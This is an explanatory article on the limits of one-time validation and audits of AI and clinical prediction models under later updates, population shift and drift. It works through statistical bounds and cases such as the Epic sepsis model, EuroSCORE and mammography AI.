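# What a one-time validation or audit can certify about an AI system that is later updated or used on new populations

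## What a validation or audit claims, and what can change afterwards

Validation and auditing are ways to check an AI system before people rely on it. In a validation study, researchers measure how well a fixed system performs on cases that its developers did not use to build it. In an audit, someone outside the team that built the system assesses the system or the company behind it against stated claims or standards. Validation is long established in medicine, but outside audits are much newer for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

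The evidence from a validation or audit comes from one version of a system, one set of cases and one period. Afterwards, the system or the setting it is used in usually changes. Developers retrain systems, providers put a new model behind an old product name, and hospitals with quite different patients adopt them. How far the original result still applies depends on the exact claim it was meant to support.

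### Validation, audit and certification

Medical statisticians classify validation by where the cases come from. Internal validation uses patients from the same population as the development data, for example a random part of that data held back for testing. It mainly catches overfitting, where a model has learned quirks of its training cases. External validation uses new patients. It is temporal when they come from the same place in a different period, and geographic when they come from another place. These definitions follow Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), who argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no prediction model is ever permanently validated.

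"Validation" can mean an independent check of a model, but machine-learning engineers often say "validation data" for the cases on which they tune a model's settings, which is nearly the opposite. To avoid this confusion, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) use "evaluation" instead in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. They also want no one to appear in both the training data and the evaluation data.

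Audits have a broader scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of leading AI developers, distinguishes verification, which confirms a specific claim such as how much computing power went into training, from evaluation, which measures or describes a system or organisation. Certifying then means stating, based on evidence, that a claim about a system holds under named conditions. Under the proposal, a certification would lapse when those conditions change.

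### Discrimination and calibration

For a model that predicts risks, "performs well" has two meanings. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above patients who don't. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the frequencies that doctors go on to observe. A model can be good at one and bad at the other, as five invented patients with a suspected tumour are enough to show:

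| Patient | Malignant? | Predicted risk | Same prediction, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80% | 40% |
| B | No | 50% | 25% |
| C | Yes | 40% | 20% |
| D | No | 20% | 10% |
| E | No | 10% | 5% |

The usual measure of discrimination is the c-statistic, also known as the AUC. It is the share of pairs, each made of one patient with cancer and one without, in which the patient with cancer has the higher predicted risk. There are six such pairs here, and the model ranks five correctly (it wrongly puts B above C), so the c-statistic is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The model is also well calibrated, at least on average, since the average predicted risk is 40% and two of the five patients (40%) have cancer.

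Halving every prediction doesn't change the ranking, so the c-statistic is still 0.83. But the average predicted risk is now 20%, half the true frequency. A surgeon who operates when the predicted risk is above 30% would have treated A, B and C using the original predictions, but would treat only A using the halved ones and miss the cancer in C.

Real studies need far more patients than this; Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. They also report that calibration usually worsens more than discrimination when a model is used in a new place or period. A validation study that reports only a c-statistic, which measures discrimination, therefore omits calibration, the property more likely to worsen later.

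### The claim in full

Written out completely, the claim behind a successful assessment looks like this:

> With 95% confidence, system f fails at a rate of at most e on cases from population P, as measured by procedure M at time t.

The system f is a particular version with particular settings, and a product name may not identify it. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what AI providers disclose about changes after release, does not count a generic name such as "latest" as a version identifier, because the provider can switch the model behind it.

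P is best understood as the rule that decides which cases belong to it, not as the list of cases that were tested. "Legal questions" is too vague to be such a rule.

M covers how the testers ran the system and what they counted as a failure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a dispute over what to count as a failure in COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica compared false positive rates between racial groups and concluded that the tool was discriminatory. Its developer replied that the scores were fair because they were calibrated across groups. Both sides could use the same data to support opposite conclusions because they had chosen different measures.

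The notation has no letter for how people use the output, but what counts as a failure depends on that use. It belongs in the claim's validity conditions, the conditions under which the conclusion is meant to hold, along with the version, settings, population and period.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) works through an example with invented numbers. An Ontario law firm tests an AI tool that drafts research memos, which lawyers then check line by line. The firm will tolerate defects in at most 3% of the checked memos. In 200 requests about termination clauses, one defective memo gets past the lawyers. The observed rate is 0.5%, but because the sample is small, the 95% upper bound is 2.35%. This is still under 3%, so the test supports the claim that the defect rate is within the firm's limit. When the firm adds irrelevant court cases to the tool's search results,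 two defective memos get past the lawyers and the upper bound rises to 3.11%, which leaves the claim unresolved under those conditions.

Reynolds applies the successful result to further requests of the same type, as long as the configuration stays frozen and the checking stays the same. The result does not cover another office, a later version of the model, or memos that no lawyer has checked.

### Five later changes

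A claim like this can stop being true without anyone noticing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a deployment claim "can lapse without an obvious failure" and lists possible causes, including fine-tuning, new sensors, new users and new tasks. Such causes can be sorted into five groups: the population, the measuring equipment or data, the passage of time, the model itself, and how it is used.

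Patient populations can differ greatly even between places that seem similar. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours across 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. The models tested ranked patients fairly well in both settings, with c-statistics of 0.90 to 0.95 at the oncology centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. The median c-statistic of 104 cardiovascular disease models fell further, from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in external validation. About a third of that drop seems to come from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank.

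A model's performance can change when the equipment changes, even if the patients stay the same. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a deep-learning model for hip fractures, which had a c-statistic of 0.78 on test X-rays. When researchers matched the fracture and non-fracture cases on age, sex and similar traits, it dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner model, order priority and other details of hospital routine, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from the circumstances of the scan, and could disappear if a hospital bought new scanners. A model trained on crude measurements can also get worse when the measurements improve.

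Time mostly has its effect through the other causes, as populations age, treatments improve, and record-keeping changes. It is listed separately because nobody decides on it, so there is no obvious moment to retest. The resulting change in measured behaviour is called drift. A model can also cause drift itself. If doctors act on a prediction of high risk and prevent the bad outcome, the prediction will look too high afterwards.

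Changes to the model itself include retraining, adding inputs, storing its numbers at lower precision, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. A provider may also replace the model.

Finally, people may use the same outputs differently. In Reynolds's law firm, 38 of the 200 drafts on termination clauses had a defect before the lawyers checked them, and one did afterwards. If the firm dropped the checking to save time, the defect rate would rise from 0.5% to 19%, with no change to the model or the requests.

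### What the old numbers still support

Even if neither the system nor the population changes, a test with no failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose testers try n independent cases and see no failures. If the true failure rate is e, the probability of this result is (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of e that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − e)^n = 0.05 gives e ≈ 3/n, since ln(0.05) ≈ −3. So 3,000 cases without a failure support a failure rate of at most 0.1%, and supporting a rate of at most one in a million takes three million such cases.

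Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the formula to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They credited it to Hanley and gave it for n above 30.

The rule holds only if the cases are independent and the testers would have noticed any failure. If the 3,000 cases are 300 questions in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a question pass or fail together, n is 300 and the bound is 1%. If the cases are independent but the testers catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence of harm from medical treatments, advises reviewers who find a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, in how many patients, and for how long.

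**A new population.** Now let the population change from P to Q. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of cases, where a case means the input together with its true outcome. It is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Give each case a loss between 0 (success) and 1 (failure). Then

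> failure rate on Q ≤ failure rate on P + TV(P, Q).

This is a standard result, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) includes a short proof. For example, suppose testers tried a system only on adults and found a bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. A new clinic has the same sort of adults, but 5% of its patients are children, so the distance between the two populations is 0.05. The test provides no evidence about children, so the system might fail on all of them, and the bound becomes 5.1%.

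The distance is also hard to measure. A new hospital may have many scans without confirmed diagnoses. It can compare those scans with the old ones, but it cannot tell whether the same scan now goes with a different diagnosis. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed, and notes that without an assumption of this kind, part of the gap cannot be determined from unlabelled data.

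**A change in prevalence.** The bound applies to failures averaged over all cases, and some of the figures that doctors care about are not averages of that sort. Take an imaginary test with a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of patients with cancer) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of patients without). Move it from a place with the malignancy rate of the oncology centres, 26%, to one with the rate of the other centres, 10%:

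| Per 1,000 patients | 26% malignant | 10% malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positive results | 234 | 90 |
| False alarms | 74 | 90 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 76% | 50% |
| Missed cancers | 26 | 10 |
| Share of negative results that are correct | 96% | 99% |
| All errors | 100 | 100 |

If the share of cancers is the only thing that has changed, the total variation distance is 0.16, so the error rate could have risen by up to 16 percentage points. It did not rise, but the share of positive results that are correct fell by 26 points, to 50%. The share of negative results that are correct rose slightly.

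This example also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% in the new place. In practice, sensitivity tends to be higher and specificity lower where the disease is more common, partly because more of the cases there are advanced.

**An updated model.** For a change to the model, the useful quantity is the share of cases on which the old and new versions give different outputs. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, call this predictive churn. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ, so

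> new failure rate on P ≤ old failure rate on P + share of cases that differ.

If the old bound is 0.1% and the two versions disagree on 2% of cases, the new bound is 2.1%. This bound is useful because disagreement can be measured without knowing the right answers, by running both versions on the same fresh cases from P and comparing their outputs. But the measured disagreement is an estimate with its own margin of error. If the versions agree on all 3,000 sampled cases, the 3/n rule gives at most 0.1% disagreement, so the combined bound is 0.2%. That bound holds with 90% confidence instead of 95%, because either estimate might be wrong.

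Accuracy scores cannot replace this comparison. In an example from Watson-Daniels and colleagues, an old model is right 90% of the time and its replacement 91%. The two might differ on only 1% of cases, if the new model corrects some old mistakes and makes no new ones, or on 19%, if it corrects every old mistake but makes new ones elsewhere. A lender that switched to the more accurate model could therefore refuse people whom the old one would have approved. Reynolds cites a data set in which researchers added irrelevant text to test questions. Across 32 pairings of model and benchmark, the median net change in score was 0.7 percentage points, while scores on individual questions moved by a median of 6.8.

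The update bound is more pessimistic for some tasks than for others. It is hardly pessimistic when the output is a plain yes or no and the old model was almost always right, because whenever the two versions differ, one of them is wrong, and it is nearly always the new one. In the 2% example, the new failure rate must be at least 1.9% if the old one was at most 0.1%. The bound is useless for a chatbot, because two good replies to the same question almost never match word for word and the disagreement is therefore close to 100%. Testers then have to judge whether the new replies are acceptable, which amounts to repeating the test.

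These bounds are worst cases, and a tighter figure requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. Suppose a system fails on 1% of patients under 50 and 4% of older patients, and the test patients were split evenly between the two groups, so the overall failure rate was 2.5%. At a new clinic, 80% of patients are over 50. The distance between the test and clinic populations is at least 0.3, so the worst-case bound on the failure rate is at least 32.5%. If the failure rate within each age group stays the same, the expected rate at the clinic is 3.4%.

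That calculation is possible only if the original testers published results by age group, which is one reason Reynolds wants developers to keep results for individual test items and not just a total. It is also valid only if 60-year-olds at the new clinic resemble those in the test, which somebody has to check with local cases. An update likewise leaves some of the old work usable. Reynolds would keep the task definitions, the rules for selecting cases and the scoring procedure, but ask for new evidence about the outputs whenever the model has materially changed.

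## An unchanged model in new hospitals: the Epic sepsis score

Hospitals often install prediction models that the developer tested elsewhere. The Epic Sepsis Model is an unusually well-documented example, because hundreds of American hospitals installed it and several research teams then tested it on their own patients.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages a patient's organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic patient records, released its sepsis model in 2018 to help staff spot the condition sooner. The model uses data already in a patient's record, such as laboratory results and medication, to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15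 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

Epic developed the model on pooled records from three health care organisations and reported a c-statistic of 0.76 to 0.83 in internal documents. When the first independent results came out, the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

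### The Michigan validation

Those results came from a 2021 study in which University of Michigan researchers compared the model's scores with what happened to patients at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The study covered about 38,500 stays by more than 27,000 adults. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

The c-statistic was 0.63, far below Epic's range. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 7% of the sepsis patients were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time.

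According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic replied that the analysis did not account for the tuning a hospital must do before real use. Epic said Michigan's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying customers could see the full formula.

The point about the threshold is partly right. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, although the model would then have missed even more cases. But Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, and the c-statistic does not depend on the threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version had fixed coefficients, so there seems to have been little else to tune.

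### What counts as sepsis, and when

A more serious problem is that Epic and Michigan defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic relied on billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered billing codes too imprecise to be meaningful to a hospital or its patients.

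The timing turned out to matter enormously. Kamran and colleagues went back to the same Michigan hospitals with a larger set of 77,582 stays and calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions:

| Predictions counted | c-statistic | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
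| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The drop in the last row means that predictions made early enough to be useful were no better than chance. The model may have been responding partly to doctors' own suspicions. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when sepsis is suspected) before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so an order for them could raise the score and send an alert to a doctor who had already acted. Part of the drop may also have occurred because records contain less information early in a stay.

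For the same model and patients, the c-statistic can range from 0.47 to 0.87 depending on the evaluation procedure. Epic's figures and Michigan's 0.63 came from different procedures, so the gap between them is poor evidence of how much the move to a new hospital reduced the model's performance.

### Results from other hospitals

Comparing several hospitals within one study reduces this problem. Lyons and colleagues did so in 2023, with more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The c-statistic ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

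The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of encounters, had the two lowest c-statistics. The two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, tied for the highest c-statistic. Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems when patients are sicker. Hospitals with rates in between fit the pattern less well. For example, one with a sepsis rate of 6.5% had a c-statistic of 0.60, while another with a rate of 8.2% had 0.70.

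None of the nine reached Epic's range, but Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues in which the model did, with a c-statistic of 0.83. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, which fits the view that Epic's figures were right for Epic's definition. It also found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alert was introduced. Dutta and colleagues distrust this figure because staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, and counting those cases lowers the death rate by itself.

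The score performed much worse in two county emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 encounters from 2023. Within a six-hour window, the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes. When sepsis at any point in the hospital stay counted, the alert caught 41.5% of cases and 31.4% of alerts were correct, but half of those correct alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

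### From the average to the next hospital

Patel and colleagues combined 11 results for the model, nine from Lyons's hospitals and two from Michigan. The pooled c-statistic was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Five of the 11 results fall outside that interval, so a hospital thinking of buying the model can't assume that its own result would fall within it.

A confidence interval of this kind says how precisely the studies have located the average over all sites. The hospital wants to know about one site, its own, and for that it needs a prediction interval, which also includes how much sites differ from each other. In the simplest case, with k sites whose results have mean m and standard deviation s, the two intervals are

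> confidence interval for the average: m ± t × s / √k
>
> prediction interval for a new site: m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t is a multiplier that depends on k and is about 2. For the 11 results, m is 0.65, s is 0.063 and t is 2.23. The first formula gives 0.61 to 0.69, almost the same as the published interval. The second gives 0.50 to 0.79, which runs from a coin flip to the middle of the range that Epic advertised.

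More studies would not narrow the prediction interval for a new hospital much. With 1,000 sites that varied as much as these, it would still extend about 0.12 either side of the average, while the confidence interval for the average itself would shrink to about 0.004 either side.

Even 0.50 to 0.79 is probably too narrow. The calculation treats the 11 results as a random sample of hospitals, but nine of the results come from one network, and the two Michigan results come from the same hospitals in overlapping periods.

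Wide intervals are not peculiar to sepsis. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting which COVID-19 patients would die in hospital, which researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The cohorts were very different, with mean ages from 45 to 71. The results were:

| Measure | Ideal value | Average | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 1 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
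| Observed deaths ÷ expected deaths | 1 | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. A new hospital could not safely correct for this by scaling the predictions down, because its own figure might be anywhere from 23 to 189, which means the model could predict either too many deaths there or too few.

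A calibration slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. Here the entire prediction interval is below 1, so even before testing the model, a new hospital can be fairly confident that it will have this fault. Good evidence from multiple sites can therefore support a firm prediction about a new one.

The same problem appears across the 104 cardiovascular models, whose median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64 on external data. Those data came from clinical trials, which tend to recruit patients who resemble each other, but adjusting for differences in patients raised the median only to 0.68.

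However, some of Epic's figures held up well. For its Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care, Patel and colleagues found a pooled c-statistic of 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. Individual results still ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The lowest came from a study of 500 COVID-19 patients, a population that a hospital would not expect in an ordinary year.

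### Is any model ever validated?

Van Calster and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that researchers should stop calling models "externally valid". They expect performance to vary because patients and measurements vary between places and over time, and they call a single external validation "only a snapshot".

Measurements of the outcome that a model is supposed to predict also vary. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52. A model that matches the labels at one hospital could look worse at another only because different people wrote the labels.

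They also argue that two common criteria for declaring a model validated have no scientific basis. Researchers may require a c-statistic above 0.7 or 0.8, or a new confidence interval that includes the old estimate. Small studies meet the second criterion more easily because their confidence intervals are wider. They also question journals that require an external validation in every paper about a new model, because researchers can then pick one favourable hospital and report only that result.

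Van Calster and colleagues make a more modest argument than the phrase "never validated" suggests, since no claim about the future could meet that standard if taken literally. They accept that good calibration in a large enough sample shows that the predictions were right in the setting of that study. They also say that good results across tens of varied locations, with recent data and little difference between sites, would be "important and reassuring", though still no guarantee for the next hospital. A model with such results would have a narrow prediction interval around a good level of performance. The Epic Sepsis Model had no such evidence behind it when hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

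### A second version, trained on local patients

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It is a different kind of model, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients before using it. Epic recommends training on at least 35,000 encounters. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

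Wong and colleagues tested the new version at four health systems, each of which had trained it locally, and ran the old version silently in the background on the same 227,091 encounters. To compare alerts fairly, they set each threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Old version | New version, locally trained |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
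| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site. Its results were close to those from Epic's own tests, which had given 0.83 to 0.86, and this time Epic's figures were, if anything, slightly low.

The score needed to catch 60% of cases still differed between sites, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. The model is also unreliable at the start of a stay, in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that period, and the study left them out.

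The new version's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues trained it on about 250,000 local encounters, then tested it silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in the north-eastern United States. The c-statistic was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

They report that the new version, unlike the old one, did not get significantly worse when they counted only predictions made before treatment. That seems too generous. Under the sepsis definition used in training, the c-statistic held up for predictions made before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for those made before the first lactate order. Lactate was the first sign of treatment in 47% of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied at Michigan, so this exception matters. Still, 0.75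 is much better than the old version's 0.47.

There is little evidence that local training caused the improvement. The new version differs from the old in other ways, and every site in the study by Wong and colleagues had trained it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local training at three hospitals around Boston and found a c-statistic of 0.86, well within the range of the trained versions. Determining whether local training helped would require running the trained and untrained versions on the same patients, which none of these three studies did.

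The 0.86 was calculated from the single highest score in each hospital stay, as in most studies of this model. When Tuttle and colleagues instead judged the predictions hour by hour, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average c-statistic fell to 0.62. There were about 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with six when they used only the highest score. Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it goes off, and simulating this lowered the c-statistic further, to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. Wong and colleagues, who used a different hourly method, saw a much smaller drop, so it would be wrong to blame the 0.62 on the lack of local training.

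### Local validation, repeated

If results vary this much, a hospital might do better to test a model on its own patients than to rely on a test done elsewhere. In 2023, Youssef and colleagues proposed replacing external validation with repeated local validation. A local test uses the same population the model is used on, so the hospital doesn't have to assume that results from elsewhere will hold there. Repeating the test accounts for changes over time.

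Milder versions of the idea now have wide support. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local validation before a hospital starts using a model. Patel and colleagues say hospitals should at least run Epic's models silently before using them, and should budget for a full local study and continued monitoring.

Cost is one of the main objections to local validation. At Mass General Brigham, a large academic system with its own digital health group, staff matched the model's inputs to local records, trained it, ran it silently for more than five months, computed three definitions of sepsis and checked 35 patient records by hand. An editorial accompanying the 2021 Michigan study, quoted by Fierce Healthcare, argued that health systems must employ data scientists for such work. It also warned that more complex models might present "insurmountable barriers to local external validation", which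 would leave more of the burden on developers.

Small hospitals also have few cases. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, which are small rural hospitals that meet certain conditions. Together they had 11,215 encounters in five and a half months, with 102 cases of sepsis under the broadest definition. At that rate, one such hospital would need 11 to 22 months to collect the 100 to 200 cases that the usual rule of thumb requires. It would need almost three years to reach the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends for training, and the oldest data might be out of date by then.

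The objection matters less for discrimination than for false alarms. Under a stricter definition, the two hospitals had only 31 cases, but the 95% confidence interval for the c-statistic was 0.82 to 0.94. That is less than half as wide as the prediction interval of 0.50 to 0.79 calculated above from 11 results for the old model, nearly all of them with thousands of cases. A small test at the hospitals where a model will be used can therefore be more informative about its discrimination there than a very large test elsewhere. Such a test is much less informative about false alarms: under a third definition, with 19 cases, the interval for a summary measure of how often alerts are correct ran from 0.04 to 0.24.

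Once a model is in use, its alerts affect the data for the next test, a problem that more money or patients would not solve. Wong and colleagues point out that an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and that those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. An alert can therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new version came in, which is some reassurance. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital's first silent test may therefore be the one least affected by the model's own alerts.

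This is a reason to keep external validation alongside local tests. Hospitals cannot silently test every model on the market, and results from many sites help them decide which models are worth testing. These results are more useful to a rural hospital with 19 cases if they include other rural hospitals, reported separately.

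## An unchanged model in later years: kidney injury, heart surgery and mammography

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients learns how the model performed during the test. Patients, treatments and equipment keep changing afterwards, even if nobody updates the model. Several research teams have followed unchanged models for years, and their results show which validation findings tend to last.

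### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that can develop during a hospital stay. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals to build several models that predict it. They then applied the models, unchanged, to admissions up to 2012.

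Van Calster and colleagues recount that the c-statistic stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period, so even an average prediction that stayed at 7.7% would have been about a quarter too high by the end. Patients also became older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, which probably pushed the predictions up further.

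Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven regression and machine-learning methods, both for kidney injury and for death within 30 days of admission. All seven lost calibration, but neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees) lost less than regressions.

The VA uses another model to compare death rates between its hospitals, and recalibrates it every year. According to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*, this accounts for changes in diagnosis, coding, treatment and outcomes. A fixed schedule can still be too slow, and Davis and colleagues recommend updating in response to periods of rapid drift as well.

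### Heart surgery

EuroSCORE, a model from the 1990s, estimates the risk that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |

The model already predicted too many deaths at the start. By the end, 37 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted. Yet the c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

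The two trends may have a common cause. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare reduced deaths, and may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on patients with higher predicted risks.

The formula behind the model helps to explain why the ranking survived. In its logistic version, EuroSCORE has the form

> log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the predicted risk, each x is a risk factor such as age, each b is the weight of that factor, and a sets the baseline. Suppose better care cuts every patient's odds of dying to a third. Three patients with predicted risks of 2%, 10% and 30% now have true risks of 0.7%, 3.6% and 12.5%. All three predictions are far too high, but the order is still right. Subtracting log 3, or about 1.1, from a would correct them all.

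The ranking suffers only when the weights also go out of date. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that some weights did. The urgency of the operation stayed about as important, while surgery on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than the fixed model assumed. Enough of the weights seem to have stayed accurate to keep the overall ranking good, but this may not be true of another model or another decade.

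### Which decisions need calibration

Correct ranking is enough when a hospital can help only a fixed number of patients. If a pharmacist can review the medicines of 50 patients a day, the hospital can choose the 50 with the highest predicted risk of kidney injury, and it would choose the same 50 if every prediction were a quarter too high.

Deciding whether to operate on one patient is different, because the patient and surgeon have to weigh the actual risk of death against the benefit. Fixed cut-offs also need calibration, as with the surgeon who operates when the predicted risk of cancer is above 30%.

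Hospitals also used EuroSCORE to judge surgeons, by comparing their patients' deaths with the number predicted. For a surgeon who performed 500 operations on typical patients at the end of the study period, the model would predict 38 deaths, whereas the actual average rate implies 14. If 25 of the patients died, the surgeon would appear to have a third fewer deaths than expected, despite having almost twice the average death rate.

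Some calibration drift is too small to affect decisions. Researchers tracked hospital models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium over several years. The models' c-statistics stayed stable, and although calibration drifted somewhat for sepsis and delirium, the researchers found no effect on the models' clinical usefulness.

### A software update on the mammography machines

The EuroSCORE drift built up over a decade. In breast screening, a similar problem appeared almost overnight.

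Researchers in north-east Scotland ran Mia, a commercial AI program, on 55,916 mammograms taken between 2016 and 2019. The study was retrospective, so it didn't affect anyone's care. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling her for more tests if the score reaches a threshold. Its maker, Kheiron, had set the threshold in advance at 0.1117.

Mia ranked the women very well, with a c-statistic of 0.95 for cancers found at screening. But at Kheiron's threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers' machines, but nobody had evaluated it on images from the machine used in Scotland, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions.

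Kheiron used part of the Scottish data to calculate a higher threshold. This revealed a second problem. On four of the five machines, Mia's recall rate jumped on a particular date. Information stored with the images showed that the jumps coincided with an update to the machines' own software.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
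| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

Mia itself had not changed. The four machines received the update at different times, so a sudden change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation. The human readers had no trouble with the new images, so staff looking at them would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

Using separate thresholds for the old and new software lowered Mia's recall rate to 13.0%. At those thresholds, Mia caught 277 of 303 cancers, compared with 261 for the first human reader. The recall rate was still above the UK programme's 9% limit, so human readers would have had to filter Mia's recommendations.

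*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with Google's mammography system. The team set the system's thresholds using images from around 2016, then ran it silently at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024. The c-statistic was 0.98 in both periods, but the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

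After about two weeks, the team adjusted the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The team wanted the rates to stay within two percentage points of the human reader's, which was then 4.7% at both services, so the adjustment succeeded only at the service with the 6.7% rate.

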